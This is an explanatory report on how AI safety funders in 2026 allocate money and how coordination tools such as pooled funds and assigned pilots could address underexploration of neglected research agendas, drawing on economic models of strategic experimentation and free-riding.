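# How AI safety funders can coordinate to fund neglected research agendas

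## Who funds AI safety research, and what underexploration means

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large, unintended harms. The companies that build AI pay for a good deal of it, and much of the rest of the money comes from philanthropy, where a small number of foundations, donor advisers and shared funds decide who gets it. These funders talk to one another and often support the same organisations, but they have no common budget, and nobody decides for all of them which lines of research the field should try. So a line of research that every funder finds interesting but slightly too risky can go unfunded, even if together they could easily afford to find out whether it works. Funders have built several tools for coordinating, including funds that pool donors' money, software that splits grants, and joint calls for proposals. It isn't obvious that these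 tools fix this problem, since most of them also have other purposes.

### The money in 2026

The fullest public list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people post funding proposals publicly. As of 1 November, Manifund expected thirteen funders to give a total of $1,852m in 2026.

| Funder | What it is | Expected 2026 giving | Where the figure comes from |
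|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; formerly Open Philanthropy | $1,000m | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $100m | Its own plan of "up to" that sum, across all its causes |
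| Astralis Foundation | Fund with over a dozen donors, in the UK and Sweden | $100m | An August job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $64m | Published results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform on which funders share evaluators and split grants | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
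| Five smaller funders | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $53m | Mostly estimates |

Coefficient Giving's share of the funding this year is 54%. In 2025 it was roughly 70%, counting only the funders for which Manifund has a figure, so the money has become less concentrated. Much of that change comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share this year is 62%.

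In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1bn to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, up from $351m in 2025 and $168m in 2024. It counted biosecurity separately, at more than $150m so far. Manifund's description of the billion as money for catastrophic risks in general is therefore out of date, as is a hiring notice from May in which Coefficient used the figure for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk combined.

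The $1,852m total counts commitments, which can cover more than one year of spending. For example, it includes the $70m or more that Coefficient's grantmakers recommended for Redwood Research, a technical lab, to use over two years. It also covers fieldbuilding, which includes courses, events and career grants that produce researchers rather than results. Nobody publishes how much of the total pays for research on any particular idea, but it must be well below $1,852m.

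Some of the money also appears twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot, a training organisation that makes its own small grants. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August and gave way to the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2m into the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund thinks this double counting is too small to change the overall picture, which seems right for the total. It matters more when counting independent sources of money. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's budget, $29m of SFF's main round and roughly $5m of Lightcone's, so about 56% of the money in the table comes from him. Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, appears in two rows. Still, a donor who gives through three channels can get three different sets of judgements, because SFF and Lightcone rely on their own outside evaluators.

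Manifund's total leaves out several government programmes, everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and NVIDIA's pledge of computing power for British researchers, which the company values at $250m over five years.

This could look different in a year. Ben Smith, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), relayed an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic has since listed. But in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's existing wealth also depends heavily on AI. If so, an AI crash would reduce their wealth as well as the new assets.

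### Agendas, and what an exploratory grant buys

When funders choose which people and organisations to support, they are also choosing among research agendas. A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem, method and reason for thinking that success would make AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts technical AI safety research into about 70 agendas. The boundaries between them are loose. In the review's *Methodology*, Arb Research acknowledges that an agenda may be united by a shared method, a shared aim or just a group of collaborators.

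Sparse coding is one example. When a language model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which is unreadable because each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers train a second, simpler network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one thing a person could recognise. They hope this will let someone look inside a model and notice, for example, that it represents its own answer as a lie.

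Researchers in agent foundations think that plans for controlling a system much more capable than people depend on ideas, such as "agent", "goal" and "optimisation", that nobody has defined well enough to prove anything about. So they work on the mathematics and philosophy of those ideas, mostly without using current models.

A grantmaker would have trouble comparing sparse coding with agent foundations. A sparse-coding team needs chips and access to a model, and it can show within months whether its features help with a practical task. An agent foundations researcher needs a salary and a patient funder, and the best result of the first few years may be a good definition, which a non-specialist will struggle to tell from a bad one.

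Exploration means paying for work on an agenda mainly to learn whether the agenda is promising. This can be worth doing even when the agenda will probably fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of working, a full research programme would cost $5m, and success would be worth $20m to the funder. Funding the whole programme at once loses $3m on average. Now suppose a $200,000 pilot would reveal whether the agenda works, so the funder pays for the full programme only if the pilot succeeds. The average result is 10% of $15m, minus $200,000 for the pilot, which is a gain of $1.3m. Real pilots are less reliable. If this one missed half of the agendas that work, the average gain would drop to $550,000, which is still better than funding nothing.

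The nine failures gave the funder a reason not to spend $5m. This makes an exploratory grant different from an ordinary long shot, which is useful only if it succeeds. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker that spun off from the Long-Term Future Fund, makes this distinction in *Our grantmaking process*, which lists information value as a consideration alongside the fund's willingness to back projects with a high risk of failure. The information is most valuable when the grantee publishes it, even if the result is negative. Other funders can then use it for free, so each has some reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Lightcone Commons describes the same problem in charitable funding generally, saying that everyone wants to be last.

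Funders already make grants of about the right size for pilots. BlueDot's Seed Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders of new AI safety organisations, starts with a stage of $200,000–$2m, followed by stages of $2m–$20m and $20m and up. But a grant's size doesn't determine whether it is exploratory. A funder may learn very little about an agenda from a $50,000 top-up for a tenth team doing what nine others do. In 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant to date, $160m, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that could test several agendas internally if its leaders choose to.

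### Neglected is not the same as underexplored

A neglected agenda has few people and little money, whether or not it deserves more. Underexploration means that funders have failed to try agendas they would collectively gain from trying, so an agenda's neglect doesn't by itself show underexploration.

Imagine two agendas with three researchers each, and keep the costs and payoffs from the example above. On the first, nobody has run the obvious pilot, and informed people give it a 10% chance. On the second, two competent teams ran good pilots some years ago, both failed for reasons everyone understands, and the chance that a further test would turn up something is now 1%. Another $200,000 pilot on the first gains $1.3m on average. On the second it loses $50,000. The staff lists look identical, but only the first agenda is underexplored. Funders were right to abandon the second, at least for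 now. (An idea that failed on the models of 2020 might deserve another look on those of 2026, so "rightly abandoned" always has a date attached.)

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, scaled back its work on them, and moved people elsewhere. That is roughly what a funder should want from exploration. Yet Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on sparse coding in the year to November 2025, so many other researchers weren't persuaded, or thought the tests had missed what the method is good for. If they eventually leave too, sparse coding will be a neglected agenda that has already been explored a great deal.

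Counting agendas has the same weakness as counting staff. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), on the review's website, lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown. Six could be far too few, or it could include every approach anyone has thought of that is worth funding.

Funders also have ordinary reasons for giving an area little money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) told applicants in its *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) that some of the 21 topics it listed were favourites and that others would face a high bar, so low funding on those others was partly deliberate. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* why organisations that Coefficient likes can still be short of money. Some want to limit their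 dependence on Coefficient, and other money is scarcer. Others could use more money but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar, or are waiting because it lacks the staff to evaluate them. He also said that in some cases he knew things about a group that made him pessimistic. Muehlhauser was discussing organisations, but an agenda pursued by only two or three of them will have the same problems.

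Sometimes there is nobody to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, but also that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found. More money alone would not have fixed the shortage of projects, because someone would also have had to recruit the researchers.

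### Putting money together, or deciding who tries what

Suppose five funders each have $1m to spare, and there are five untested agendas plus one popular agenda with many experienced teams.

In one arrangement, the funders each add $1m to a common pot and ask a good committee to pick the best proposals. The committee reasonably finds that the strongest five come from the experienced teams, and funds those. Applicants fill in one form instead of five, but the field learns nothing about the five untested agendas. This is aggregating money, which means combining or matching funds without settling which agendas get tried. A different committee might choose to explore, but the arrangement doesn't require it to.

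In the other arrangement, the five funders agree that each will spend its $1m testing a different agenda. The total is the same, and if the grantees do their work, the funders get evidence on five questions. This is assigning exploration, which means deciding that a particular party will pay to test a particular neglected agenda.

Assigning agendas to funders has drawbacks that a common pot avoids. One of the five will probably draw an agenda it thinks is hopeless, and may fund it half-heartedly. The agreement could also be a mistake, if the experienced teams were the better use of the fifth million. And a funder that has been assigned an agenda still needs a researcher to work on it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) advertises "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and offers to pay for people who will take them on. This is closer to assignment than a common pot is,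 because Coefficient has named work it wants done, but each problem stays untested until a suitable founder turns up.

### Whether the field explores too little

People who know the field well disagree about this. In May, Dan Braun argued in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that job and funding incentives are biased against ambitious research, and thanked those who had taken risks on directions that hadn't worked out. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that he was glad of some ambitious work but thought mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, which includes sparse coding) had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have been doing more useful work. He couldn't think of ambitious directions he wished the incentives favoured more. On his view, the field made a serious mistake by putting too much work into an exciting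 idea, and a push for more exploration could easily repeat it.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle this soon, because nobody knows the best allocation to compare the actual one against. A Coefficient grantmaker called the organization's technical safety strategy "currently underdeveloped" in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. Results also arrive slowly and remain disputed. About a decade after Coefficient began funding AI safety, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that its early bets in the field have "aged really well", but a commenter under Muehlhauser's post called its early grant to OpenAI fairly terrible in hindsight. Agendas that nobody funded provide even less evidence, because they have no results to review.

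The best evidence for concern comes from Coefficient, the largest funder. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it conceded that it held a concentrated share of the money and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It said, for example, that it had been slow to act on the view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and that it was glad AISTOF, a much smaller funder, had been independently funding some of that work in the meantime. The dominant funder was therefore late on a large question, but that question was how much to spend on technical research as a whole, so the example doesn't show that any particular agenda went untested.

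## Why separate funders may explore too little

We can't tell from past grants whether AI safety funders explore too little, but economic theory gives a reason to suspect they do. Each funder may wait for another to pay for a test whose result they can all use. Economists call this free-riding, and they have worked out in some detail how much it reduces the testing a group does. However, they assume in their models that each party cares only about its own payoff, which is a strange assumption to make about philanthropists. If it is wrong, free-riding matters much less.

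### A model of testing when everyone sees the results

The standard model comes from *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005). A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the players choose which machine to play. Each of N players has a steady budget and repeatedly chooses how to divide it between two options. The safe option pays a known amount s per unit of time. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and at the start nobody knows which. If it is bad, it never pays anything. If it is good, it pays lump sums at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time, for an average payoff of g per unit of time, which is more than s. Players discount future payoffs at rate r and see all of each other's choices and payoffs.

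For an AI safety funder, the safe option could be another grant to an established team, and the risky option a grant for an untested agenda. A success would be a result showing that the agenda works. Keller and colleagues had other cases in mind, such as health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug.

Since a bad option never produces a success, the first success proves that the option is good, and everyone switches to it permanently. Until then, each test without a success makes everyone slightly more pessimistic. A funder stops paying to test an agenda once the probability of success falls below a threshold called the cutoff belief.

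If the N players act together to maximise their total payoff, they should all test while the probability that the option is good is above

μs / ((μ+N)(g−s) + μs), where μ = r/λ,

and all stop when it falls below that. The quantity μ is high when players are impatient or when good options take a long time to produce a success.

The formula comes from comparing the expected loss and gain from one last short test. At the current probability p, a player who tests gives up s and earns gp on average, an expected loss of s − gp per unit of time. Successes arrive at an expected rate of λp. After a success, each player earns g instead of s from then on, which is worth (g−s)/r today, so the expected gain to all N players is Nλp(g−s)/r per unit of time, or Np(g−s)/μ. Setting the loss equal to the gain and solving for p gives the cutoff.

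If s = 1, g = 3 and μ = 1, the cutoff is 1/5, or 20%, for a lone funder and 1/13, or about 7.7%, for five funders acting together. These values of s, g and μ are illustrative, not estimates for a real agenda. They would fit a case where one funder's full budget produces a success on a good agenda about every five years, and funders discount the future at 20% a year.

Now suppose an agenda has a 15% chance of being good. Testing it means giving up 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 per unit of time. A lone funder expects a benefit of 0.30, so it doesn't test, but five funders acting together expect 1.50 between them, so they should.

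### Why five separate funders stop where one would

Keller and colleagues describe several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour where no player would gain by changing course alone. In nearly all of them, testing stops at the lone player's cutoff, however many players there are. Five separate funders would therefore usually stop at 20% rather than continue towards 7.7%, even though they can learn from each other.

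The last funder still testing as the probability falls towards 20% faces the same cost and private benefit as it would on its own, because the others have stopped. It would continue below 20% only if its tests could get the others to do something useful for it. But only a success would get them testing again, and after a success there is nothing left to learn. So the last funder also stops at 20%, and no one tests agendas with probabilities between 7.7% and 20%, even though they are worth testing jointly.

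The loss rises across that range. By the paper's formula for the value of acting together, five funders each gain less than 1% over staying on the safe option if the agenda starts at 10%, about 6% if it starts at 15%, and almost 14% if it starts just under 20%. Separate funders therefore lose the most by passing over agendas that a single funder finds almost good enough to test.

Funders also give up too early on agendas they do start testing. If funders initially give a good agenda a 50% chance of being good, five funders acting separately will abandon it before its first success 25% of the time, compared with about 8% if they act together.

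Free-riding also causes delay. In the equilibrium where all five funders behave alike, they start holding back once the probability falls below about 32%. At 25%, a lone funder would spend its whole budget on testing, but each of the five spends only about 3%. Together they spend about a sixth of what a lone funder would.

Taking turns reduces the delay. Keller and colleagues show that when players alternate, they learn faster the more equally they share the testing, but they still stop at the lone player's cutoff. The exception is when players swap roles infinitely often, in ever smaller steps. Then nobody is ever the last to test, and they can get arbitrarily close to the joint cutoff. This probably has no practical use for funders, because they make decisions at separate moments, and Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that these equilibria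 have no equivalent in that case.

### Results that don't settle the question

In AI safety research, one success rarely proves that an agenda works. For example, a sparse autoencoder that detects one kind of lie may miss another. This weakens the argument for stopping at 20%, which assumed that a success leaves nothing more to learn.

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studied an earlier version of the problem, in which payoffs are noisy and evidence builds up gradually. It also found free-riding, because information is a public good, but it identified an opposing effect, which later papers call the encouragement effect. A promising result makes the other players more willing to test, and the first player can learn from their tests. So each player has a reason to test a bit more now to bring the others in sooner. A funder might pay for a pilot in the hope that a good early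 result will persuade a larger funder to pay for the follow-up.

Encouragement may close only a small part of the gap. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players where good news is never conclusive. A lone player would stop testing when the current probability falls to 45%, and five players acting together would stop at 27%. When all five act separately but follow the same rule based on that probability, they stop at 40%.

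Hörner and colleagues also show that the players can do better by threatening that if anyone shirks, everyone will stop testing. A player who shirks would then lose all of the information, not just its own contribution, so each player weighs roughly what the group would weigh. When evidence arrives as a noisy continuous stream, this threat can get separate players to keep testing until the joint cutoff. But the threat isn't credible when a single success settles the question, because everyone will want to use a proven option no matter who shirked, so even in the best equilibrium the players stop at the lone player's cutoff.

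AI safety funders seem unlikely to use this threat. The result requires that players can revise their decisions very frequently, but Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. To punish another funder, a funder would also have to abandon research it thinks could prevent a catastrophe, so others probably wouldn't believe the threat.

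Publishing results may reduce exploration. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) analyse two players who take turns and can see whether the other is testing, but not what the other found. If results were public, every equilibrium would have exactly as many failed tests as a lone player would run before giving up. When results are private, the players never run fewer tests than that. In equilibria where they don't randomise, they run between one and two times the number of failed tests that would be best for them jointly.

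A player who keeps testing may have had a success, so seeing it continue makes the other player more optimistic and more willing to test. This gives a player a reason to keep testing even if it has had no success. A funder would be doing much the same thing if it renewed a disappointing grant and let others think it had seen good results.

This is a reason to doubt that publication alone increases exploration, but it isn't a good argument for secrecy. When results are secret, the players can overspend, and they have to guess at findings they could have read. A funder that has already committed to paying for a test can't free-ride on that test, so publishing the result has much less downside.

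### Free-riding in the laboratory

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) turned the model into a computer game that 100 people played at a university in Sydney. Participants played in groups of two or three and could switch between a safe option and a risky one at any time. The safe option paid 10 points a second. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. Each group played six games, which ended at random times, after two minutes on average, and everyone received cash for one of the games.

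In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for all members or bad for all of them, so players could learn from each other. In the other half, each player's option was good or bad independently of the rest, so players could see their partners' results but couldn't learn anything about their own option from them.

At probabilities between 23%, where a lone player should stop, and about 35%, a player does better to test if nobody else is testing and to wait if somebody is.

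| | Players could learn from each other | Players' options were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing in that range, pairs | 50.5% | 77.6% |
| Time spent testing in that range, groups of three | 51.0% | 77.9% |
| Time with exactly one player testing, pairs | 63.4% | 19.8% |
| Time with exactly one player testing, groups of three | 49.7% | 8.0% |
| Average points per player, pairs | 1,236 | 1,031 |
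| Average points per player, groups of three | 1,420 | 981 |

(The rows on exactly one player testing cover all probabilities, up to the group's first success.)

So people tested much less when they could learn from others, but some of the drop doesn't fit the theory. Players who could learn from each other also tested less at high probabilities, where testing was the best choice whatever their partners did. In pairs, the figures at those probabilities were 67.5% for players who could learn from each other and 89.9% for those who couldn't. Hoelzemann and Klein speculate that the players who tested less were trying to free-ride at the right moment and misjudged when that was. The drop in pairs was larger in the range where free-riding makes sense, and this difference was statistically significant, but they found no statistically significant difference in groups of three.

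Few games reached probabilities below the lone player's cutoff, where the model predicts that nobody tests, so the experiment provides less evidence about this range. In the longest game, pairs who could learn from each other still spent 51% of their time testing, and groups of three spent 33%. With independent options, the figures were 66% and 76%. So players didn't stop as abruptly as the model predicts, but in this range too they tested less when someone else might do it for them.

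The players who could learn from each other also earned more points, despite the free-riding. They seem to have done this partly by taking turns. They switched options about three times per game, compared with less than once for players in the other pairs, even though dividers between the desks limited communication. The experiment suggests that funders who share their findings would learn less than they could, but more than they would in isolation, so free-riding is a poor reason not to share.

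### Funders who share a goal

The participants in Sydney kept their own winnings, and each player in the model keeps its own payoff. This fits oil companies looking at the same new field, another of Keller and colleagues' examples, but it fits philanthropists much less well. Someone who gives money to make AI safer gets what they want when AI becomes safer, whoever paid for the research.

If five funders had identical goals and beliefs, each would count the gains from everyone's grants when deciding whether to pay for a test. Each would therefore keep testing down to 7.7%, just as they would if they decided jointly. None would free-ride, even without an agreement or a shared fund.

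This objection removes much of the worry, but probably not all of it. Funders may care somewhat more about grants they can take credit for, or about the parts of the problem they specialise in. If each funder gives the other four funders' gains half the weight of its own, the same cost-benefit comparison gives a cutoff of 1/9, or about 11%.

Unequal budgets also reduce the problem. Suppose one funder controls half the money in the five-funder example. Even if it cares only about what its own grants achieve, it can redirect half of the total budget after a success, so it would keep testing down to 12.5%. Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of this year's money in Manifund's count, so it has less reason than any other funder to wait for others to pay.

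Selfish free-riding therefore probably accounts for little of any underexploration in AI safety. Funders might still leave a promising agenda untested for other reasons, and coordination would help with some of these much more than others.

### What can still go wrong

Even funders who agree about everything can each assume that another will pay for a project. The hypothetical pilot described earlier cost $200,000 and had a 10% chance of a $15m net gain, so it was worth $1.5m before its own cost. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that someone else will pay for this pilot. Its own grant then has only a 10% chance of making a difference, so the grant is worth $150,000, less than its $200,000 cost, and the funder reasonably declines. If all five funders reason this way, the pilot goes unfunded even though they all want it.

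This obstacle is the easiest for a coordination tool to remove. It may be enough for one funder to tell the others that it will pay, or for all of them to say that they won't. At the moment, funders often have to guess what the others will fund. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, complains that people outside the large funders can't see many of the constraints on what those funders support, and calls on the funders to be more open about what they will and won't fund. But a vague statement of interest could make things worse if others take it as a promise.

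Differing values are harder to deal with. Jaan Tallinn's priorities, as listed by Manifund, include speed limits for AI, liability laws, off-switches, and constructive uses such as AI healthcare technology. Another funder could be just as worried about AI and want none of these. Coefficient Giving has said that its largest funding partner, Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), sometimes turns down opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding. It gave the example of some conservative policy groups, which may not be a good fit. Good Ventures once withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking across all causes, and told the affected grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

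In 2025, Coefficient said that it could typically point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It was trying to attract donors at the time, and some of the difference exists because policy groups benefit from varied sources of money. But funders with identical goals and no restrictions would have closed most of a gap that large.

A coordination tool can help funders who value the same agenda find each other, but it can't make funders want the same things. If only two of the five funders would value an agenda's success, those two should test it together down to about 14%, and no one should expect the other three to join. A tool could also let funders trade, with one paying to test an agenda it doesn't much care about in return for similar help later.

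Shared mistaken beliefs could be the most damaging obstacle, because none of the funders would notice them. Suppose an agenda has a 15% chance of success, but all five funders estimate 3%. Even if they cooperated perfectly and tested every agenda above a joint cutoff of 7.7%, they would never test this one. Talking more among themselves might only make them more confident in their estimate.

Exploration benefits when some funders reach their views separately. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of rating a particular agenda highly enough to test it. The chance that at least one tests it is 67% if they judge independently, but only 20% if they all follow the same adviser. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that donors commonly take their cues from the same few advisers, and so end up with similar views and a similar tolerance for risk. A tool that combines everyone's judgement into one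 decision can therefore reduce exploration, even while it improves the average decision. Independence also has a drawback, which is that the funder that goes ahead may be the one that most overestimated the agenda, but this mistake wastes fairly little money if the grant is only for a pilot.

When a project proves embarrassing, only its funder's reputation suffers, though everyone can use the results. Large funders may have the most to lose, since one bad grant can damage the other work they support. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons in 2026, argued in 2025 that concerns about the reputations of Moskovitz and Good Ventures had increasingly constrained Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2023, according to the Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy disputed his account. Funders can partly solve the reputational problem by agreeing that the one with the least to lose will make the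 grant, but they can't do much about a project that would embarrass the whole field.

Slow results make testing less attractive for everyone. If successes on a good agenda in the example came a fifth as often but were each five times as valuable, the lone funder's cutoff would rise from 20% to 29%, and the joint cutoff from 7.7% to 20%. An agenda with a 15% chance of being good would then not be worth testing, even for five funders acting together. Agent foundations may be in this position, depending on how soon one expects powerful AI. Coordination can't speed up the research, but it can stop a funder from quitting after one year on a question that everyone knew would take three.

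The problem of unpublished results is easier to solve, because funders can require grantees to write up what they found. Without these write-ups, a second funder may pay for a test that has already failed, or may reject an agenda because a team dropped it without explaining that the reasons were unrelated to its merits.

### Five questions for judging a coordination tool

These obstacles suggest five questions to ask about any tool that funders use to coordinate. The questions were devised for this report, based on the model and the ways it fails to fit philanthropy, and neither funders nor economists have adopted them as a standard.

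1. Have the funders named the agenda? If they have only agreed to support "neglected" or "high-risk" research, each can still assume that another will take the proposals it finds least appealing. They need to be specific enough that an outsider could check later whether anyone tested the agenda.

2. Have they reserved the money? An untested agenda with a 15% chance will keep losing to established teams if it has to compete with them in every round and each funder applies its own cutoff. A reserve also protects slow research from a change of mood halfway through. The reserve has to be large enough for a real test, since a token grant could fail without telling anyone much about the agenda.

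3. Is someone answerable for getting the test done? This could be a funder, a programme officer or an outside organisation, as long as the others know who it is and can ask what happened. That person may have to recruit a researcher, and should think the agenda has a chance, since someone who considers it hopeless could run a weak test and feel vindicated by the result.

4. Will someone publish the results, including failures? The other funders need enough detail to tell whether the idea failed or the team did. Since publication by itself can encourage funders to wait for each other, it works best when a particular party has already committed to paying.

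5. Have the funders said when they will stop or expand? In the model they can calculate this. With one success expected every five years from one funder's full budget, five funders testing a 15% agenda together should give up after about nine months without a success. After a single success they should all move their money in. Real results are more ambiguous, so funders have to decide beforehand what would count as good enough to expand and what would count as failure. If they don't, the grantee's supporters can always ask for one more year, and an early success can sit unused because nobody had agreed to pay for the next stage.

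Funders have assigned the exploration of an agenda only if they have named the agenda, reserved money for it and made someone accountable. A tool that does none of this only pools money, though it may still be useful, for example by saving applicants time or moving money faster. Even when funders meet all three conditions, the agenda may not be a sensible choice.

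## Pooled funds run by one team

In a pooled fund, one team of managers spends several donors' money. This should lead to more exploration, because when the managers decide whether to pay for a test, they can count what every donor in the pool would gain from the result. But the managers' judgement also replaces the donors' separate judgements, so an agenda the managers dislike loses several chances of funding at once.

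### From donation to report

Donors can pick a pooled fund whose remit they like and stop giving if it disappoints them, but its managers decide how to use the money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began making small grants to early projects in 2017, had about $3.7m left when its managers stepped back in August 2026. Its lead explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had set aside about $2.8m for existing applicants and similar projects. They gave the other $0.9m to a new fund with a different team.

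The managers then look for projects. LTFF took applications from anyone and received 878 in the year to March 2023. Other pooled funds rely mostly on their managers' own searches and contacts. EA Funds, which hosted LTFF and runs its successor, argues that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for. That helps unfamiliar agendas, provided the managers can recognise good ones.

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund told donors how it judged proposals. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was then 2.9. Averaging disadvantages proposals that managers disagree about. A proposal with scores of 5, 1 and 1 averages 2.3 and fails, while one with three 3s passes. An untested agenda may well get the first set of scores. With those scores,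 it would have passed before November 2022, when the threshold was 2.0. A fund with more money can set a lower threshold and so tolerate more disagreement.

Legal risk to the charity that pays the grants can also limit which grants a fund makes. LTFF's lead wrote that many of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time the lead considered fewer of these grants.

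Finally, the fund reports on its grants. LTFF kept a public database, but Manifund found about 123 grants missing from it, and LTFF's last written report covered grants up to March 2024. Outside evaluations are scarce too. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, by the donor adviser Giving What We Can, describes an attempt to evaluate funds working on global catastrophic risks in 2026. Giving What We Can approached eight funds, but only one, a nuclear weapons fund, was available and ready.

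### What pooling does to the cutoff

If three of the five funders in the earlier example pool their budgets, and the manager counts the gains to all three, then N = 3 in the formula for the cutoff belief. The cutoff is then 1/9, or about 11%, compared with the 20% at which each funder would have stopped alone.

No funder acting alone would test the agenda with a 15% chance of being good, but the pooled fund's manager does. The expected benefit the manager counts, 0.90 per unit of time, exceeds the cost of 0.55.

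The manager then has to keep paying after the point where each donor, considering only its own return, would have quit. If the probability starts at 20% and the pool spends its whole budget on testing, it takes about fourteen months without a success for the probability to fall to 11%. The chance of seeing no success in those fourteen months is 90%. A manager who needs a success to show at the next fundraising round, or whose donors can leave after a bad year, has a reason to stop at 20% like everyone else. The lower cutoff therefore depends on donors understanding what they are funding and staying through long periods without a success.

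The two funders outside the pool will probably explore less. Alone, either would keep testing until the probability fell to 20%. With the pool testing at full strength, the same model implies that both do better to wait once it falls below about 29%. The group loses little testing as a result. At 25%, five separate funders who all behave alike would together spend a sixth of one budget on testing, while the pool spends three whole budgets and the outsiders spend nothing.

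Getting funders to join is harder, because outsiders get the results without paying. On an agenda that starts at 15%, each member of the pool is about 2% better off than if it had stayed with the safe option, and each outsider is about 8% better off. If the agenda starts just under 20%, a member gains about 8% by staying in the pool and about 12% by leaving, as long as the other two carry on.

These figures assume selfish funders. Donors who share a goal have less reason to leave the pool, but pooling also lowers their cutoff by less. The pool helps them mainly by settling who will pay.

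### How the funds differ

| Fund | Money | People | Remit | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, closed August 2026 | Just under $35m in more than 820 grants since 2017 | Mostly part-time managers | Early projects, in later years mostly on AI | Most of its grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | Seed grant of about $0.9m | One full-time grantmaker | Early projects on AI and its effects, usually $10,000–$150,000 each | No grants yet by 1 November |
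| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $40m expected in 2026 | About one | Urgent gaps in AI safety | Running totals |
| Shared Horizons, run by Astralis | $5.8m in its pilot | Part of a staff of 12 | AI governance, mainly in Europe and China | No totals |
| Frontier AI Fund, run by Longview | Undisclosed; 18 organisations in nine months | Part of an AI team of 10 | Research, policy and advocacy on the most advanced AI | A report for large prospective donors |

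The Transformative AI Fund replaced LTFF and has nearly the same remit, but it has a full-time team. LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. Speaking personally, LTFF's lead argued that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply enough to back overlooked or "low status" ideas with conviction, though other managers may disagree. EA Funds chose full-time staff because it wants to answer applicants quickly and reliably, which part-timers find hard. LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023 and 20 in 2025, and its managers' other commitments probably explain part of the fall.

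If LTFF's lead is right, the new fund will be faster but less willing to back strange agendas. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with sample write-ups of what it funded and why, the first before the end of 2026. These reports will show which agendas the fund backs, but they may not include enough detail about failed projects for another funder to learn from them.

AISTOF prioritises speed. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and runs it more or less alone. A single manager can back an unusual idea without persuading a committee. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has raised more than $30m and committed more than 150 grants. Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the fund's estimated giving, so outsiders can't tell how much has gone to neglected agendas.

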